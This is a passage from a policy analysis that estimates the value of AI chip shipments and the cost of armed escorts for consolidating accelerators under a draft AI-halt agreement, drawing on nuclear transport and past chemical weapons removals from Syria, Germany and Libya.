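Dollar value is a poor guide to how much the loss of a load would harm an agreement. The trailer of TPU v7s has more computing capacity than the trailer of GB300 racks, at about a third of the price. The load of H20s costs more than the TPUs and has less than a tenth of their capacity. An insurer would worry most about the GB300 racks, but an inspector should worry at least as much about the TPUs. Thieves would probably find TPUs harder to sell, because Google and Broadcom have only recently begun selling them directly to other companies, according to Epoch AI, but resale would matter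 less to a government that wanted to divert them.

The 5,600 H100e in one trailer of compute trays could reach the draft agreement's limit on training runs in about two days, and the 2,200 H100e in one trailer of racks could reach it in just over five. These times assume the efficiency at which sixteen H100s would take two years. Anyone with the trays would first have to set up suitable power supplies, liquid cooling and a fast network, which would take much longer than two days.

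Loads from small clusters are worth less because they contain fewer chips. At $25,000 per chip, a cluster of 500 H100s is worth $12.5 million, a cluster of 100 is worth $2.5 million, and the three servers that just exceed the threshold are worth $600,000.

### The value of the whole stock

Multiplying units by prices in Epoch AI's January table gives about $304 billion for chips sold through late 2025. Nvidia accounts for 46% of the chips and 79% of the value, while Google accounts for 27% of the chips and 7% of the value.

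Epoch AI has since replaced its estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips with Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million. This lowers the number of chips by 1.1 million but their total value by only about $4 billion.

A newer Epoch AI dataset on chip spending sums to about $355 billion for 2023 through 2025. This total is higher partly because the dataset covers all of the last quarter of 2025, when buyers spent $60 billion, and partly because it uses higher H100 prices. The dataset also adjusts for inflation. The difference gives some idea of how much reasonable price assumptions can change the total.

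The value has roughly doubled since then. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 cost an average of about $13,000 per H100e. If the 33 million H100e added in 2026 cost between $10,000 and $13,000 each, buyers spent $330 billion to $430 billion on them. Added to the $355 billion, that makes $685 billion to $785 billion, or roughly $750 billion. If servers and networking add about a quarter to the price of the chips, the total would exceed $900 billion.

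This is what owners paid for the chips. Replacing them would cost less, at $500 billion to $650 billion for 50 million H100e of new capacity priced at $10,000 to $13,000 per H100e. However, factories would probably have no capacity to spare under an agreement to halt AI development, and the purchase price is a better basis for estimating the value owners would want to insure.

Dividing $750 billion by the 26,000 loads in the central case of a full move gives an average of $29 million per load.

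### Whole racks or separate trays

Shipping trays alone would take about 700 fewer loads per million GPUs than shipping full racks, but it would mean handling and counting 250,000 trays instead of 13,900 racks. A single tray is also much easier to lose or steal than a 1.5-tonne rack. A careful inspector would want to check the serial numbers inside a rack too, so the difference in inspection work is somewhat smaller than the difference in item counts. With whole racks, though, the inspector could do that once at the origin, seal the cabinet and then check the seal on arrival.

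The risk of damage matters more than the number of trucks. A million B300s are worth $43 billion, so if taking the racks apart broke an extra 0.1% of them, the loss would be $43 million, or about $61,000 for each of the 700 loads saved. Removing the trays would then be worthwhile only if an escorted load cost more than $61,000, even before counting the extra labour.

Nobody knows whether the additional breakage would be above or below 0.1%. Trays are designed to slide out and have quick-disconnect coolant fittings, so removing one is fairly routine. But Lenovo assembles and tests its racks at the factory so that customers can install them directly, and taking one apart undoes some of that work. Vibration, leaks or a fall off a loading ramp can also damage full racks.

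Even full racks need some preparation. Lenovo ships its racks with pressurised nitrogen inside instead of water, and rates them for temperatures as low as −40°C in that state. The minimum is 5°C with water inside and 10°C with a glycol mixture, so movers would have to drain the racks before a winter journey.

The main advantage of putting more chips in each truck is that the same number of guards can protect more chips. Fuller trucks don't obviously reduce the expected loss from theft. If every truck has the same chance of being robbed, halving the number of trucks halves the expected number of robberies but doubles the loss from each one. Fuller trucks also increase the most that one robbery could take, and a $95 million trailer may attract thieves who would ignore a $37 million one.

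A split shipment would keep much of that advantage. The compute trays could travel under guard, in 450 loads per million GPUs, and the cabinets, switches and power supplies could follow as ordinary freight. A crated rack without its compute trays weighs about 1.1 tonnes, so a trailer could carry 17, and the remaining equipment would need about 800 loads. The total would rise from 1,160 loads to about 1,250, but about 60% fewer would need guards. If the consolidation site already had empty racks of the right model, most of the unguarded loads would be unnecessary.

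## What standing armed transport services cost and carry

The Office of Secure Transportation (OST), the US agency that moves nuclear weapons by road, had a budget of $449 million in fiscal 2026 and probably around 350 armed agents. That is nearly $1.3 million per agent. A convoy costs $2 million to $3 million on average, although an extra one costs far less when OST has agents and trucks to spare. The US Defense Department sends missiles and explosives much more cheaply, in commercial trucks with two vetted drivers. It makes nearly 50,000 such shipments a year, probably for less than $10,000 each.

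### How OST moves its cargo

OST belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. NNSA says OST carries weapons, weapon parts, enriched uranium and plutonium in heavily modified trailers, with armed federal agents in separate escort vehicles. A control centre in Albuquerque tracks every convoy around the clock. OST also briefs police forces across the country and identifies in advance where convoys can shelter from bad weather.

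The size of a convoy is not public. NNSA's *Then and now secure transportation* mentions 18-wheel trucks, in the plural, and specialised escort vehicles. An OST recruiter quoted in FreightWaves' *What's it like hauling nuclear weapons across the country?* says every vehicle carries several agents, who share the driving, communications and security. A convoy of three trucks and three escort vehicles with three agents each would have 18 agents, but these vehicle and agent numbers are guesses.

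According to an old NNSA fact sheet, *Office of Secure Transportation*, agents can travel continuously for up to 32 hours, sleeping in berths in the vehicles, before they must get eight hours in a stationary bed. They may not exceed 65 miles per hour. At an average of 50 miles per hour, a convoy could cover 1,600 miles before its first long stop.

The work also involves many people and vehicles outside the convoy itself. *Detailed Information on the National Nuclear Security Administration*, a White House assessment last updated in 2008, explains that contractors drive empty trucks to the loading point, while government aircraft fly the agents to the start of a convoy and home again. This saves the agents time, but OST has to maintain its own small air service.

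OST has not lost a cargo since it was created in the mid-1970s, but that record does not show how many guards a convoy needs. According to the White House assessment, OST doubled the resources for each convoy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it had lost no cargo before then either.

### What drives the budget

Congress gave OST $354 million in fiscal 2025 and $449 million in fiscal 2026. The Department of Energy has requested $587 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* divides the money as follows, in millions of dollars:

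| Purpose | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New armoured trailer | 104 | 130 | 196 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and agents' equipment | 60 | 71 | 148 |
| Staff pay, travel and support | 118 | 149 | 144 |
| Buildings, communications and computers | 40 | 55 | 54 |
| Training and security technology | 24 | 34 | 35 |
| Programme management | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 354 | 449 | 587 |

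The two increases have different causes. Staff costs accounted for $31 million of the $95 million rise in 2026, the largest part. OST was struggling to hire and keep agents, and it got approval for a 10% salary supplement on top of a 3.8% raise for law enforcement officers.

Nearly all of the $138 million rise requested for 2027 is for equipment. Of that, $64 million would go toward replacing one of OST's Boeing 737s, which is about 40 years old, and $65 million toward the new trailer. Staff costs would fall by $5 million, because OST expects to have more junior agents and fewer senior ones. The request also includes money for vehicles that can defend a moving convoy against drones.

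The new trailer, the Mobile Guardian Transporter, will replace one that OST has used since the late 1990s. The first of the old trailers cost $2.7 million in 1998. The Department of Energy plans to spend $1.87 billion on the new one through fiscal 2031, counting $627 million from before 2025, and expects the first production unit in 2029. If that money paid for a fleet of 42, the number of trucks OST had in 2017, each trailer would cost about $45 million including development. The final cost could be higher, since the plan doesn't indicate that production will end in 2031.

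The aircraft and the trailer programme are poor guides to the cost of guarding an ordinary truck. The 2026 budget is $318 million without the trailer programme, and the 2027 request is $327 million without either. Roughly $320 million a year is therefore a better estimate of what OST needs to keep running, though it still includes routine replacement of older vehicles.

### Agents, convoys and miles

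The best series on OST's workload is almost twenty years old. It comes from the White House assessment, which tracked agents, convoys, and an official cost per convoy. The last column below gives the number of convoys multiplied by that cost.

| Fiscal year | Agents | Convoys | Official cost per convoy | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 248 | 78 | $2.20 million | $172 million |
| 2004 | 283 | 91 | $1.95 million | $177 million |
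| 2005 | 318 | 106 | $1.90 million | $201 million |
| 2006 | 324 | 93 | $2.10 million | $195 million |
| 2007 | 351 | 113 | $1.69 million | $191 million |

OST was running at full capacity in those years. In 2003 it met only 80% of transport requests, and an advisory board had to rank the rest. The plan was to reach 420 agents and 150 convoys a year by about 2009.

Hiring was slow. After retirements and resignations, OST gained 103 agents in four years, or about 26 a year. A security clearance backlog delayed recruits, and some agents left for jobs in homeland security. By April 2012, agent staffing was at 85% of the authorised maximum, according to NNSA's *Office of Secure Transportation Twenty-Five Year Site Plan* (2012).

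Conditions were no better five years later. The Star Tribune's *Troubled agency is responsible for moving the nation's most lethal cargo* (2017) reported a staff of 322 against a planned 370. More than a third of the workforce worked over 900 hours of overtime a year, or more than 22 extra 40-hour weeks. About half the tractors were over 15 years old. OST had cancelled weapons and tactics classes in 2011 and 2012 to save money. One former Marine quit after three years because the job paid about $73,000, less than he had earned in the military, and kept him away from his family for weeks at a time.

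These staffing figures are old, and the recent pay increases may have helped staffing. The 2027 request covers 506 federal employees, including pilots, control-room staff and managers as well as agents. An assumption of 350 agents, about 70% of the total, fits the older figures reasonably well.

The most recent figure for trips is from 2024, when NNSA reported nearly 250 missions. These include moving equipment for training, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the 113 convoys of 2007. The number of convoys with nuclear cargo could still be close to 113.

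The mileage figures don't resolve the question either. NNSA reports more than 140 million miles since 1975, or about 2.8 million a year, and the Star Tribune's figure was 3 million. Dividing 3 million miles among 113 convoys gives 26,500 miles each, enough to cross the United States about nine times. The total must therefore count each vehicle separately, include a lot of training and driving without cargo, or both.

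### Cost per agent and per convoy

Dividing each budget by the number of agents gives an average cost per agent:

| Year | Budget | Agents | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $216 million | 351 | $615,000 |
| 2017 | $237 million | 322 | $736,000 |
| 2026, without the new trailer | $318 million | 350 (assumed) | $910,000 |
| 2026, whole budget | $449 million | 350 (assumed) | $1.28 million |

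Mother Jones' undated article *Nuclear Weapons on a Highway Near You* puts OST's spending at $250 million a year for 350 couriers, or $714,000 each, which is between the 2007 and 2017 figures. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 60% since 2007, so the 2007 figure is about $980,000 in today's money. Excluding the new trailer, the cost per agent has stayed about the same after inflation.

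The cost per convoy is harder to estimate because the current number of convoys is unknown. The official figure for 2007 was $1.69 million, or $2.7 million at today's prices. That figure apparently excludes some costs, since OST's whole budget that year divided by 113 convoys is $1.91 million, or about $3.1 million today.

The 2026 budget gives a wider range. Excluding the new trailer, it is $318 million, or $2.8 million per convoy if OST still runs 113 a year and $1.3 million per mission if it runs 250. Using the whole budget raises these figures to $4 million and $1.8 million. A reasonable working figure for an average convoy is $2 million to $3 million, or $700,000 to $1 million per load if the convoy has three loaded trucks.

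A cost per agent-day is more useful for planning an escort because convoys differ in size. The table below assumes that an agent guards cargo 100 days a year and spends the remaining days on training, rest, leave and travel to the starting point.

| What the cost includes | Cost per person per year | Cost per agent-day |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, travel and support only | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| All running costs | $910,000 | $9,100 |
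| Whole 2026 budget | $1.28 million | $12,800 |

The first row is OST's staff account divided by all 502 employees in the 2026 budget, while the other two rows are the larger totals divided by the 350 agents.

The assumption of 100 days could be badly wrong. A five-day convoy with 18 agents uses 90 agent-days, so 113 such convoys would have used about 10,200 agent-days in 2007, or only 29 days for each of the 351 agents. That is hard to reconcile with the overtime. The convoys must have been bigger or longer than this, or the agents must have spent most of their time on other duties. If 29 days is right, the running cost per agent-day is over $30,000.

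Spending on NNSA's site guards supports the figure of $300,000 per person. NNSA employs more than 2,200 armed officers to protect its laboratories and plants, and the Department of Energy budgeted $666 million for them in 2026, including their training, weapons and vehicles. For a new escort force that would not need aircraft or bomb-proof trailers, $300,000 is a better starting point than OST's $1.28 million, though officers at fixed sites do not have the hotel bills or long drives that escorts would.

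### Why one more convoy costs less than the average

Judging by the implied totals, OST's spending from 2003 to 2007 depended little on the number of convoys. OST ran 35 more convoys in 2007 than in 2003, but the implied total rose by only $19 million, or about $550,000 per additional convoy, less than a third of the average cost per convoy. Inflation over those four years could explain the whole increase. From 2006 to 2007, the number of convoys rose by 20 while the implied total fell.

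OST has to be ready at all times, so it pays its agents, control centre, aircraft crews and mechanics whether or not a convoy leaves that week. Its travel account for 2026 was $8 million, or $32,000 for each of 250 missions, and that also had to cover training trips and inspections. Fuel, overtime and wear on the vehicles would add to this, but an extra trip with idle trucks and rested agents might still cost less than a tenth as much as the average mission.

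Once its agents are fully booked, though, OST must recruit and train more, obtain their security clearances and buy vehicles before it can add another convoy. Its history suggests that this takes years. A small increase in work could therefore cost much less than the average cost implies, and a rapid expansion could cost more.

The budget also includes costs that have little to do with guarding a truck. OST's aircraft also serve NNSA's counterterrorism office. Its agents undergo medical and psychological screening because they work with nuclear weapons, and its trailers have to protect a bomb in a crash. Independent experts told reporters in 2017 that the trailers could also deliver electric shocks, fill with immobilising foam and blow up their own axles to prevent towing. The public figures do not list these costs separately. Secrecy adds further costs for classified communications and background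 checks.

The budget excludes some costs. Laboratories and military bases load and unload the trucks with their own staff, and local police spend time preparing for emergencies on the road. A new service would have to obtain the same help.

### Commercial trucks with vetted drivers

The Defense Department relies on commercial trucking companies for nearly 90% of its shipments of security-sensitive material, such as missiles, explosives and rifles. *Defense Transportation* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, counted nearly 50,000 shipments in fiscal 2014, more than 400 times the number of OST convoys in 2007. The Defense Department hired 55 companies for this work between 2011 and 2014.

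The amount of protection depends partly on the cargo. The Defense Department sorts most of it into four security risk categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| I | Stinger and Javelin missiles with their explosive rounds |
| II | M4 rifles, grenades, mines |
| III | Mortar tubes, grenade launchers, bulk explosives |
| IV | Handguns, shotguns, ammunition without explosive projectiles |

Certain shipments require two drivers with security clearances, one of whom must stay with the truck at all times. A satellite system tracks the truck from pickup to delivery. If something goes wrong, the driver can press a panic button, and an operations centre staffed day and night can call the local police. Drivers who need to stop can park in secure areas on military bases, though GAO had found a year earlier that some bases turned them away.

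Of the four levels of protection introduced earlier, this is sealed and tracked freight with some of the benefit of an unarmed escort. The second driver stays with the load as a witness, but works for the trucking company and would be unlikely to stop an armed gang. The Defense Department accepts that risk even when shipping shoulder-fired missiles that could bring down an airliner.

The system tracks 150 to 275 shipments on a typical day. Since 50,000 shipments a year is about 137 a day, each one probably spends one to two days on the road.

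No average price per shipment appears to be public, so the figure below is an assumption. Ordinary American truckload freight costs roughly $2.50 a mile. If the second driver, the clearances and the tracking double that, a 1,500-mile trip costs $7,500. Armed escort in an OST convoy, at $750,000 or more per truck, would cost about a hundred times as much. At $7,500 each, 50,000 trips would cost $375 million, less than OST's entire 2026 budget.

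GAO mostly criticized how the Defense Department checked the trucking companies. The Defense Department required them to have a satisfactory safety rating from the Department of Transportation, but 7 of the 55 had no rating and 12 had ratings that were at least 20 years old. Defense officials said the seven unrated companies carried only general goods such as sensitive documents. The department's own inspections made up for some of the gaps, but it ignored public records of individual violations, including drug violations by drivers carrying hazardous materials. It rejected GAO's recommendation to use these records, partly because they do not separate military shipments from a company's other work.

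GAO also found that the Defense Department collected reports of incidents without looking for patterns. Trucks on these shipments had 749 mechanical breakdowns in four years, or about one for every 270 shipments if the number of shipments was similar each year. Among the companies that had breakdowns while carrying the most dangerous cargo, 98% had stops of more than two hours. The department fully investigated very few incidents, and it failed to identify the root cause in three of the four it investigated after the start of fiscal 2012.

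These are failures of maintenance and supervision. GAO's review focused more on safety than theft, and it does not show how often thieves tried to rob the trucks. A breakdown is still a security problem, because a truck full of missiles stopped beside a highway for two hours is easier to attack than a moving one. A planner who chose this cheaper service would do well to spend some of the savings on newer trucks and a spare tractor nearby.

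### Routine waste shipments to New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is an underground repository in New Mexico for transuranic waste, mostly tools, clothing and debris contaminated with plutonium during weapons production. Trucks have brought waste there from laboratories and former weapons sites since 1999. The Department of Energy (2022) counted 13,206 shipments by the end of September 2022, or about 560 a year. Those shipments delivered about 72,000 cubic metres of waste, or 5.4 cubic metres each.

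Of the three services, this one is the most like a long consolidation campaign, because it collects material from scattered places and takes it all to one site. Its shipment rate is far from steady. WIPP received only 235 shipments in fiscal 2022, less than half its long-run average. Underground accidents in 2014 closed it to new waste for about three years, and every site with waste to ship there had to wait.

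The published shipment totals do not include a transport cost. Dividing WIPP's budget by its shipments would overstate that cost, because most of the money goes to digging out salt, ventilating the tunnels and burying the waste. Commercial carriers do the driving, so the price per mile should be much closer to the Defense Department's than to OST's, although the heavy shipping casks add to it. The trip length used above comes from the same department's wider programme of hazardous shipments, which covered more than 6 million miles in just over 4,000 shipments in fiscal 2021, an average of about 1,500 miles each.

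Recent figures from one sender suggest that trucks rarely limit the pace of shipments. ExchangeMonitor's *N3B boss says contractor making strides on WIPP shipments in fiscal 2026* (2026) reports that N3B, the contractor clearing old waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory, sent 64 shipments in the nine months to the end of June, which N3B called its most productive year since its contract began in 2018. Los Alamos is only about 350 miles from WIPP, so one truck making a round trip every four days could have carried them all. Preparing the waste and getting it accepted at WIPP probably took much more effort than the driving.

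## What past removals of chemical weapons took

In 2014, Syria took 168 days to move about 1,170 tonnes of chemicals from 12 storage sites to a port. It made 20 guarded movements and finished four and a half months late. In 1990, the US Army emptied a nerve agent depot in West Germany on schedule, using 28 road convoys over 38 days. The US operation cost about $4.2 million per road convoy in today's money, including a voyage to the Pacific but not the special containers.

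These campaigns resemble a chip consolidation more than OST's regular work does, because each had a fixed stock to clear, a deadline and a temporary organisation. The public records cover dates much better than costs. The weight of the German shells and the daily cost of the warships off Syria are assumptions.

### Syria, 2013 to 2014

The Chemical Weapons Convention normally requires countries to destroy their chemical weapons at home and not send them abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, made an exception for Syria because it was fighting a civil war when it joined in 2013. The UN Security Council backed the decision.

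Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. According to Equipo Nizkor's *All Syrian Category 1 chemicals destroyed* (2014), Syria destroyed 133 tonnes of this inside the country, all of it isopropanol, a common solvent also used to make sarin. About 1,170 tonnes had to be shipped abroad.

The first of twenty movements of Syria's chemicals to the port of Latakia was on 7 January 2014 and the last was on 23 June, according to OPCW's *Overall Report on the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2014). The chemicals filled 182 twenty-foot shipping containers, according to the *Workshop on the Lessons Learned from the International Maritime Operation* (2015), a review by the UN, OPCW and the countries that supplied ships. The average movement was about nine containers and 58 tonnes, but the first carried only 16 tonnes in nine containers, as The World (2014) reported. If each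 truck carried one container, the whole campaign took 182 truckloads, about as many as Nvidia's racks filled in two weeks in mid-2025.

Syria's government was responsible for packing the chemicals, driving them to Latakia and guarding them until they were loaded onto Danish and Norwegian cargo ships. Its army escorted them by road, but no count of the soldiers appears to be public. After the third shipment, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission listed naval escorts from China, Denmark, Norway and Russia, with Britain joining in international waters. In July, the Danish cargo ship transferred the most dangerous chemicals to an American vessel, the Cape Ray, at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro. Italy and Germany escorted the Cape Ray, whose crew neutralised the chemicals at sea.

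The inspection team was small. The United Nations' *Letter dated 25 April 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014) puts OPCW's staff at 12 people in Damascus and Latakia, plus a logistics officer in Beirut. At the storage sites, inspectors compared the chemicals with Syria's declaration, listed what went into each container, took random samples and sealed the doors. At the port, they checked the lists and seals again and verified the contents of some containers. They relied on cameras where a site was too dangerous to visit.

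*Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) concludes that these records gave adequate assurance that nobody had diverted any chemicals in transit. Trapp wrote the review for the OPCW, whose staff commented on a draft, so it was not an independent audit. Still, the inspectors had records from both ends of the journey and from the ports and plants that received the chemicals, and a large theft would have had to go undetected in all of them.

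Other countries donated much of the equipment. UN News' *Syria* lists 3,000 drums, GPS locators and loading gear from the United States, large and armoured trucks from Russia, and ten ambulances and surveillance cameras from China. By July 2014, 24 countries and the European Union had contributed €50.3 million to the OPCW's trust fund for destroying the chemicals abroad.

### Why Syria missed its deadlines

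The most dangerous chemicals, called Priority 1, were supposed to leave Syria by 31 December 2013 and the rest by 5 February 2014. The first trucks reached Latakia a week after the first deadline. In mid-February, Syria proposed finishing at the end of May. OPCW's planning group responded by proposing 31 March, and nine days later Syria offered 13 April. Syria later gave itself until 27 April for two sites it considered inaccessible, and missed that date too.

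The causes changed over time:

- In December, the director-general of OPCW blamed security, clearance procedures for equipment in transit and bad weather, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW Executive Council receives destruction plan for Syrian chemical weapons*. Packing materials had been due to start arriving in Damascus only on 2 December, four weeks before the first deadline.
- In late March, fighting broke out north of Latakia. Syria sent the troops who had been guarding the chemicals to fight, and removals stopped for two weeks.
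- In late April, armed opposition groups took over two emptied facilities near the last storage site, outside Damascus, and cut it off by road. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 May 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014) describes how a chartered aircraft flew in packing materials while the government waited for a safe road out.

The last site held only about 8% of the chemicals, but waiting for it took two months, more than a third of the campaign.

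Syria moved its chemicals faster after the March halt, even though it limited the size of its convoys for safety. The next seven movements carried about 500 tonnes in three weeks, while the first eleven had carried 575 tonnes in about eleven weeks. A "movement" may have included several convoys, which would explain how smaller convoys could carry more per movement.

It is unclear how much of the delay was avoidable. The danger was real, and mortar fire injured two local UN and Joint Mission employees in May. But by late March Syria had shipped more than 80% of the lower-priority chemicals and only about 35% of Priority 1, which should have gone first. The Priority 1 sites may have been harder to reach safely, or the government may have been reluctant to give up its best weapons.

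Danish and Norwegian vessels had reached Cyprus in December, so the delay kept them on station at least three times as long as the original timetable implied, and some governments had to renew their funding and approvals. The Norwegian cargo ship left in June without all of its cargo, and hydrogen fluoride meant for Texas went to Britain on the Danish ship. Countries at the 2015 workshop said their costs had "far exceeded" what they first expected, but the published account of the workshop gives no amounts.

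### West Germany, 1990

The United States kept more than 100,000 artillery shells filled with the nerve agents sarin and VX at a depot near Clausen, West Germany. GAO's *Chemical Warfare* (1991) describes their removal to Johnston Atoll, an American island in the Pacific where the Army planned to destroy them. The American and West German governments agreed in 1986 to remove the shells by 1992, and in 1989 they changed the target to late 1990.

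Trucks carried the shells to an Army depot at Miesau between 26 July and 1 September. Trains took them to the port of Nordenham between 12 and 19 September. Two ships left on 22 September and arrived on 6 November. They went around South America without stopping and refuelled at sea three times, because every port call would have needed its own security.

Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, reports that a US military police company guarded 28 road convoys and that 80 West German police accompanied the trains. German soldiers also helped with security, and firefighters and medical teams stood by. At sea, soldiers on board guarded the cargo and a guided missile cruiser sailed with the ships. GAO recommended strengthening the guard on board against helicopter attack, but the Defense Department preferred to rely on the cruiser. There were no significant security incidents.

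Packaging problems came much closer to stopping the operation than any attacker did. The Army ordered airtight steel boxes for the shells from a contractor in Germany, then changed the design 18 times. More than 1,500 boxes failed their acceptance tests because of a misunderstanding about the door flanges. In April 1990, production stopped because the money ran out. Congress had capped spending on the move until the plant on Johnston Atoll proved that it could destroy live nerve agents. The West German government paid to finish the boxes, and the last ones arrived on 22 August, almost four weeks after the convoys began.

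The ordinary shipping containers were a problem too. At least 80% of the Army's roughly 4,200 ammunition containers fell short of international safety standards. Shortly after one container passed inspection, GAO's staff found that its roof was so rusty that rain came through. The inspectors had been checking roofs only from the inside. The Army repaired 315 containers for the move.

GAO put the cost of the operation at $53 million, 26% over budget, and listed two further container bills separately. Adding them gives this breakdown, in 1990 dollars:

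| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Airtight steel boxes | $13.6 million |
| Repairs to shipping containers | $1.4 million |
| Trucks, trains, ships, guards, training and planning | $46.6 million |
| Total | $61.6 million |

None of this money paid for destroying the shells, but the third row includes some costs specific to nerve agents, such as making the ships' holds airtight and supplying the crews with filtered air. GAO did not separate these costs.

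### Libya, 2016

Libya's removal was smaller and much faster. OPCW (2016) dates the departure to 27 August, about a month after the Security Council endorsed the plan in July. DW's *Libya's toxic chemicals stockpile transported abroad* reports that a Danish cargo ship collected 500 tonnes at the port of Misrata and that a British warship escorted it through the Mediterranean. The cargo included 23 tanks of chemicals. The Local's *Libya's last chemical weapons reach Germany for destruction* (2016) reports that it reached a destruction plant in Munster, Germany, on 8 September, so the journey took less than two weeks. Some news reports put the sailing on 30 August.

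The main reason for the difference is probably that Libyans had already brought the chemicals to a port before the foreign ships came, as the Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* notes. The ships did not have to wait for one convoy after another. Peace does not explain the difference, because Libya was also unstable. Syria had also set a legal precedent for sending such chemicals abroad, and the countries involved had recent practice. Ten countries assisted. Neither the total cost nor the number of trucks and guards on the Libyan side appears to be public.

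### Cost per tonne and per trip

GAO gives the number of German shells but not their weight. A 155-millimetre shell weighs roughly 45 kg and an 8-inch shell roughly 90 kg, so 100,000 of them would weigh between 4,500 and 9,000 tonnes, depending on the mix. American prices are about two and a half times what they were in 1990, so the $46.6 million for transport and escort would be about $118 million today.

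The trust fund for Syria is a poor basis for estimating the cost of removal per tonne. It works out to €43,000 per tonne, but donors gave the money mainly for destruction. Up to €25 million went to a later agreement with UNOPS, a UN agency that manages projects, to demolish production facilities and support OPCW's work in Syria. The fund also excludes the cost of the warships and most of the donated equipment.

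Suppose that five warships at $100,000 a day each and two cargo ships at $30,000 a day each stayed for the full 168 days. The sea leg would then have cost roughly $94 million, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. If the work had ended on 5 February as planned, 30 days at the same rates would have cost $17 million, so delay would account for more than four-fifths of the total.

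| | Syria, 2014 | West Germany, 1990 | Libya, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 1,170 tonnes | 4,500 to 9,000 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Road trips | 20 | 28 | Not public |
| Days for the road leg | 168 | 38 | Not public |
| Days from first departure to last delivery | 195 | 104 | 13 |
| Known personnel and escorts | Syrian troops, 13 OPCW staff, warships from five countries | Military police company, 80 German police, soldiers on the ships, one cruiser | One British warship |
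| Transport and escort, today's dollars | $94 million (sea only, assumed rates) | $118 million | Not public |
| Cost per tonne | $80,000 | $13,000 to $26,000 | Not public |
| Cost per road trip | $4.7 million | $4.2 million | Not public |

The two costs per road trip are close only by coincidence, because the Syrian figure excludes the road journey, while the German one includes trucks, trains and ships.

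Both are above the $2 million to $3 million for an average OST convoy, mainly because of the ships. The guards on the German roads were probably a small part of the cost. If the military police company had 150 soldiers and all of them worked on the convoys for 38 days, they worked 5,700 soldier-days, or about 200 per convoy. At $300,000 per person per year, the rate suggested earlier for a new escort force, that work would cost $4.7 million today, or 4% of the $118 million.

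A trailer of Nvidia's GB300 racks carries about $2 million worth of chips per tonne of equipment. Even the upper German figure of $26,000 per tonne would add only 1.3% to that.

### What carries over to chips

A host government that guards its own cargo also controls how fast the cargo moves. The foreign ships had to wait for Syrian trucks, and the inspectors could only urge the government to hurry. Moving chips within one country would not require a Security Council resolution, but every move would still depend on that country's police or soldiers. A deadline based on the number of chips moved would also let a reluctant government send its weakest chips first, much as most of Syria's less dangerous chemicals left before the Priority 1 stock. Setting the milestones in H100e would address this, because weaker chips would count for less.

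The same inspection method would work well for chips, which should be easier to identify than chemicals. In Syria, inspectors did only a quick random screening at Latakia with a portable spectrometer, and laboratory analysis had to wait until the chemicals were abroad. Staff at a consolidation site could read a serial number in seconds and test a server as soon as it had power and cooling.

Inspectors could verify only what Syria had declared. When the final containers left, *The Last of Assad's Known Chemical Weapons Are Now Out of Syria* (Barnes, 2014) warned that a secret arsenal might remain. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, its successor opened more suspected sites to inspectors. The Media Line's *Syria Launches Historic Plan To Dismantle Remaining Chemical Weapons* reports that the OPCW has identified more than 100 previously undisclosed sites that need inspection.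 Not all of them will contain weapons, but Syria declared only 23 sites in 2013. Undeclared chip clusters would pose the same problem for inspectors.

In most countries with many AI chips, routes would be safer than in Syria, so the German record is the better guide to the risk of attack. But the German guards drove from one depot to another 28 times and could learn the road. Escorts collecting chips from small clusters would have to visit thousands of buildings, most of them only once. Even at the German pace of three convoys every four days, a single team would need 13 years for 3,500 trips.

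The destination has to be ready before the trucks leave. The port of Gioia Tauro completed the transfer between ships within 48 hours, but the transfer was hard to arrange. No country wanted unlimited liability for an accident, and UNOPS stepped in to hire the port's operator. UNOPS says it signed an agreement with a company minutes before a midnight deadline. Johnston Atoll had too little room to store the shells from Germany in the usual way, so the Army planned to pack them too tightly for easy inspection. Racks packed that tightly into a half-finished data centre would be hard to count, and their owners couldn't use them until the site had enough electricity. Someone would also have to accept liability for damage to chips worth up to $95 million per trailer.

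Delays would cost less on land, provided the escorts had other work. A warship off Syria had little to do while it waited, but guards whose pickup falls through could collect from another owner nearby. Libya's approach would also help. Owners or local freight companies could bring small clusters to a guarded depot, and the armed escort would start there with full trucks. Syria did something similar during the halt in March, moving chemicals from vulnerable sites to safer ones. The chips would have less protection on the way to the depot, which may be acceptable for a few servers at a time.

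### What does not carry over

Most of the special equipment was needed because the cargo could kill people. Chips need no airtight boxes, gas detectors, decontamination stations or medical teams trained for nerve agents. In Germany, the boxes and container repairs were 24% of the total cost, and the ship conversions and emergency crews added an unknown amount. Chips do need crates and padded frames, and a late supplier could delay a chip move, as one nearly delayed the German move. But a badly made crate would put only the server at risk, not people nearby.

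Public opposition to moving accelerators should be milder for the same reason. Environmental groups sued to stop the German shipment and lost, and the Italian parliament held a special hearing on the transfer at Gioia Tauro. A consolidation plan would face different lawsuits, probably from owners unwilling to give up control of their hardware.

Theft is the one risk that could be worse with chips than with chemical weapons. Few criminals could sell a nerve agent shell, and anyone who tried would attract the attention of several governments. A stolen server has many potential buyers, who can use it without special skills or protective clothing. The absence of significant security incidents in Germany is therefore weak evidence that thieves would not target GPUs in transit.

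## The escort workload and bill for the chip stock

Guarding every load in a full move of the world's 35 million accelerators would take about 2,800 armed escorts for one year and cost around $1.6 billion, or 0.2% of the chips' value. The small-cluster move, which is closest to the draft agreement, would take about 560 escorts and cost $0.3 billion. Either amount is a tiny fraction of the cost of new buildings to house the chips. Time is a bigger problem than cost, because the draft's deadline is shorter than the training course for a nuclear courier.

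### From loads to guards

Three steps turn a number of loads into a number of guards. An agent-day is one escort officer working for one day.

- Convoys = loads ÷ trucks per convoy
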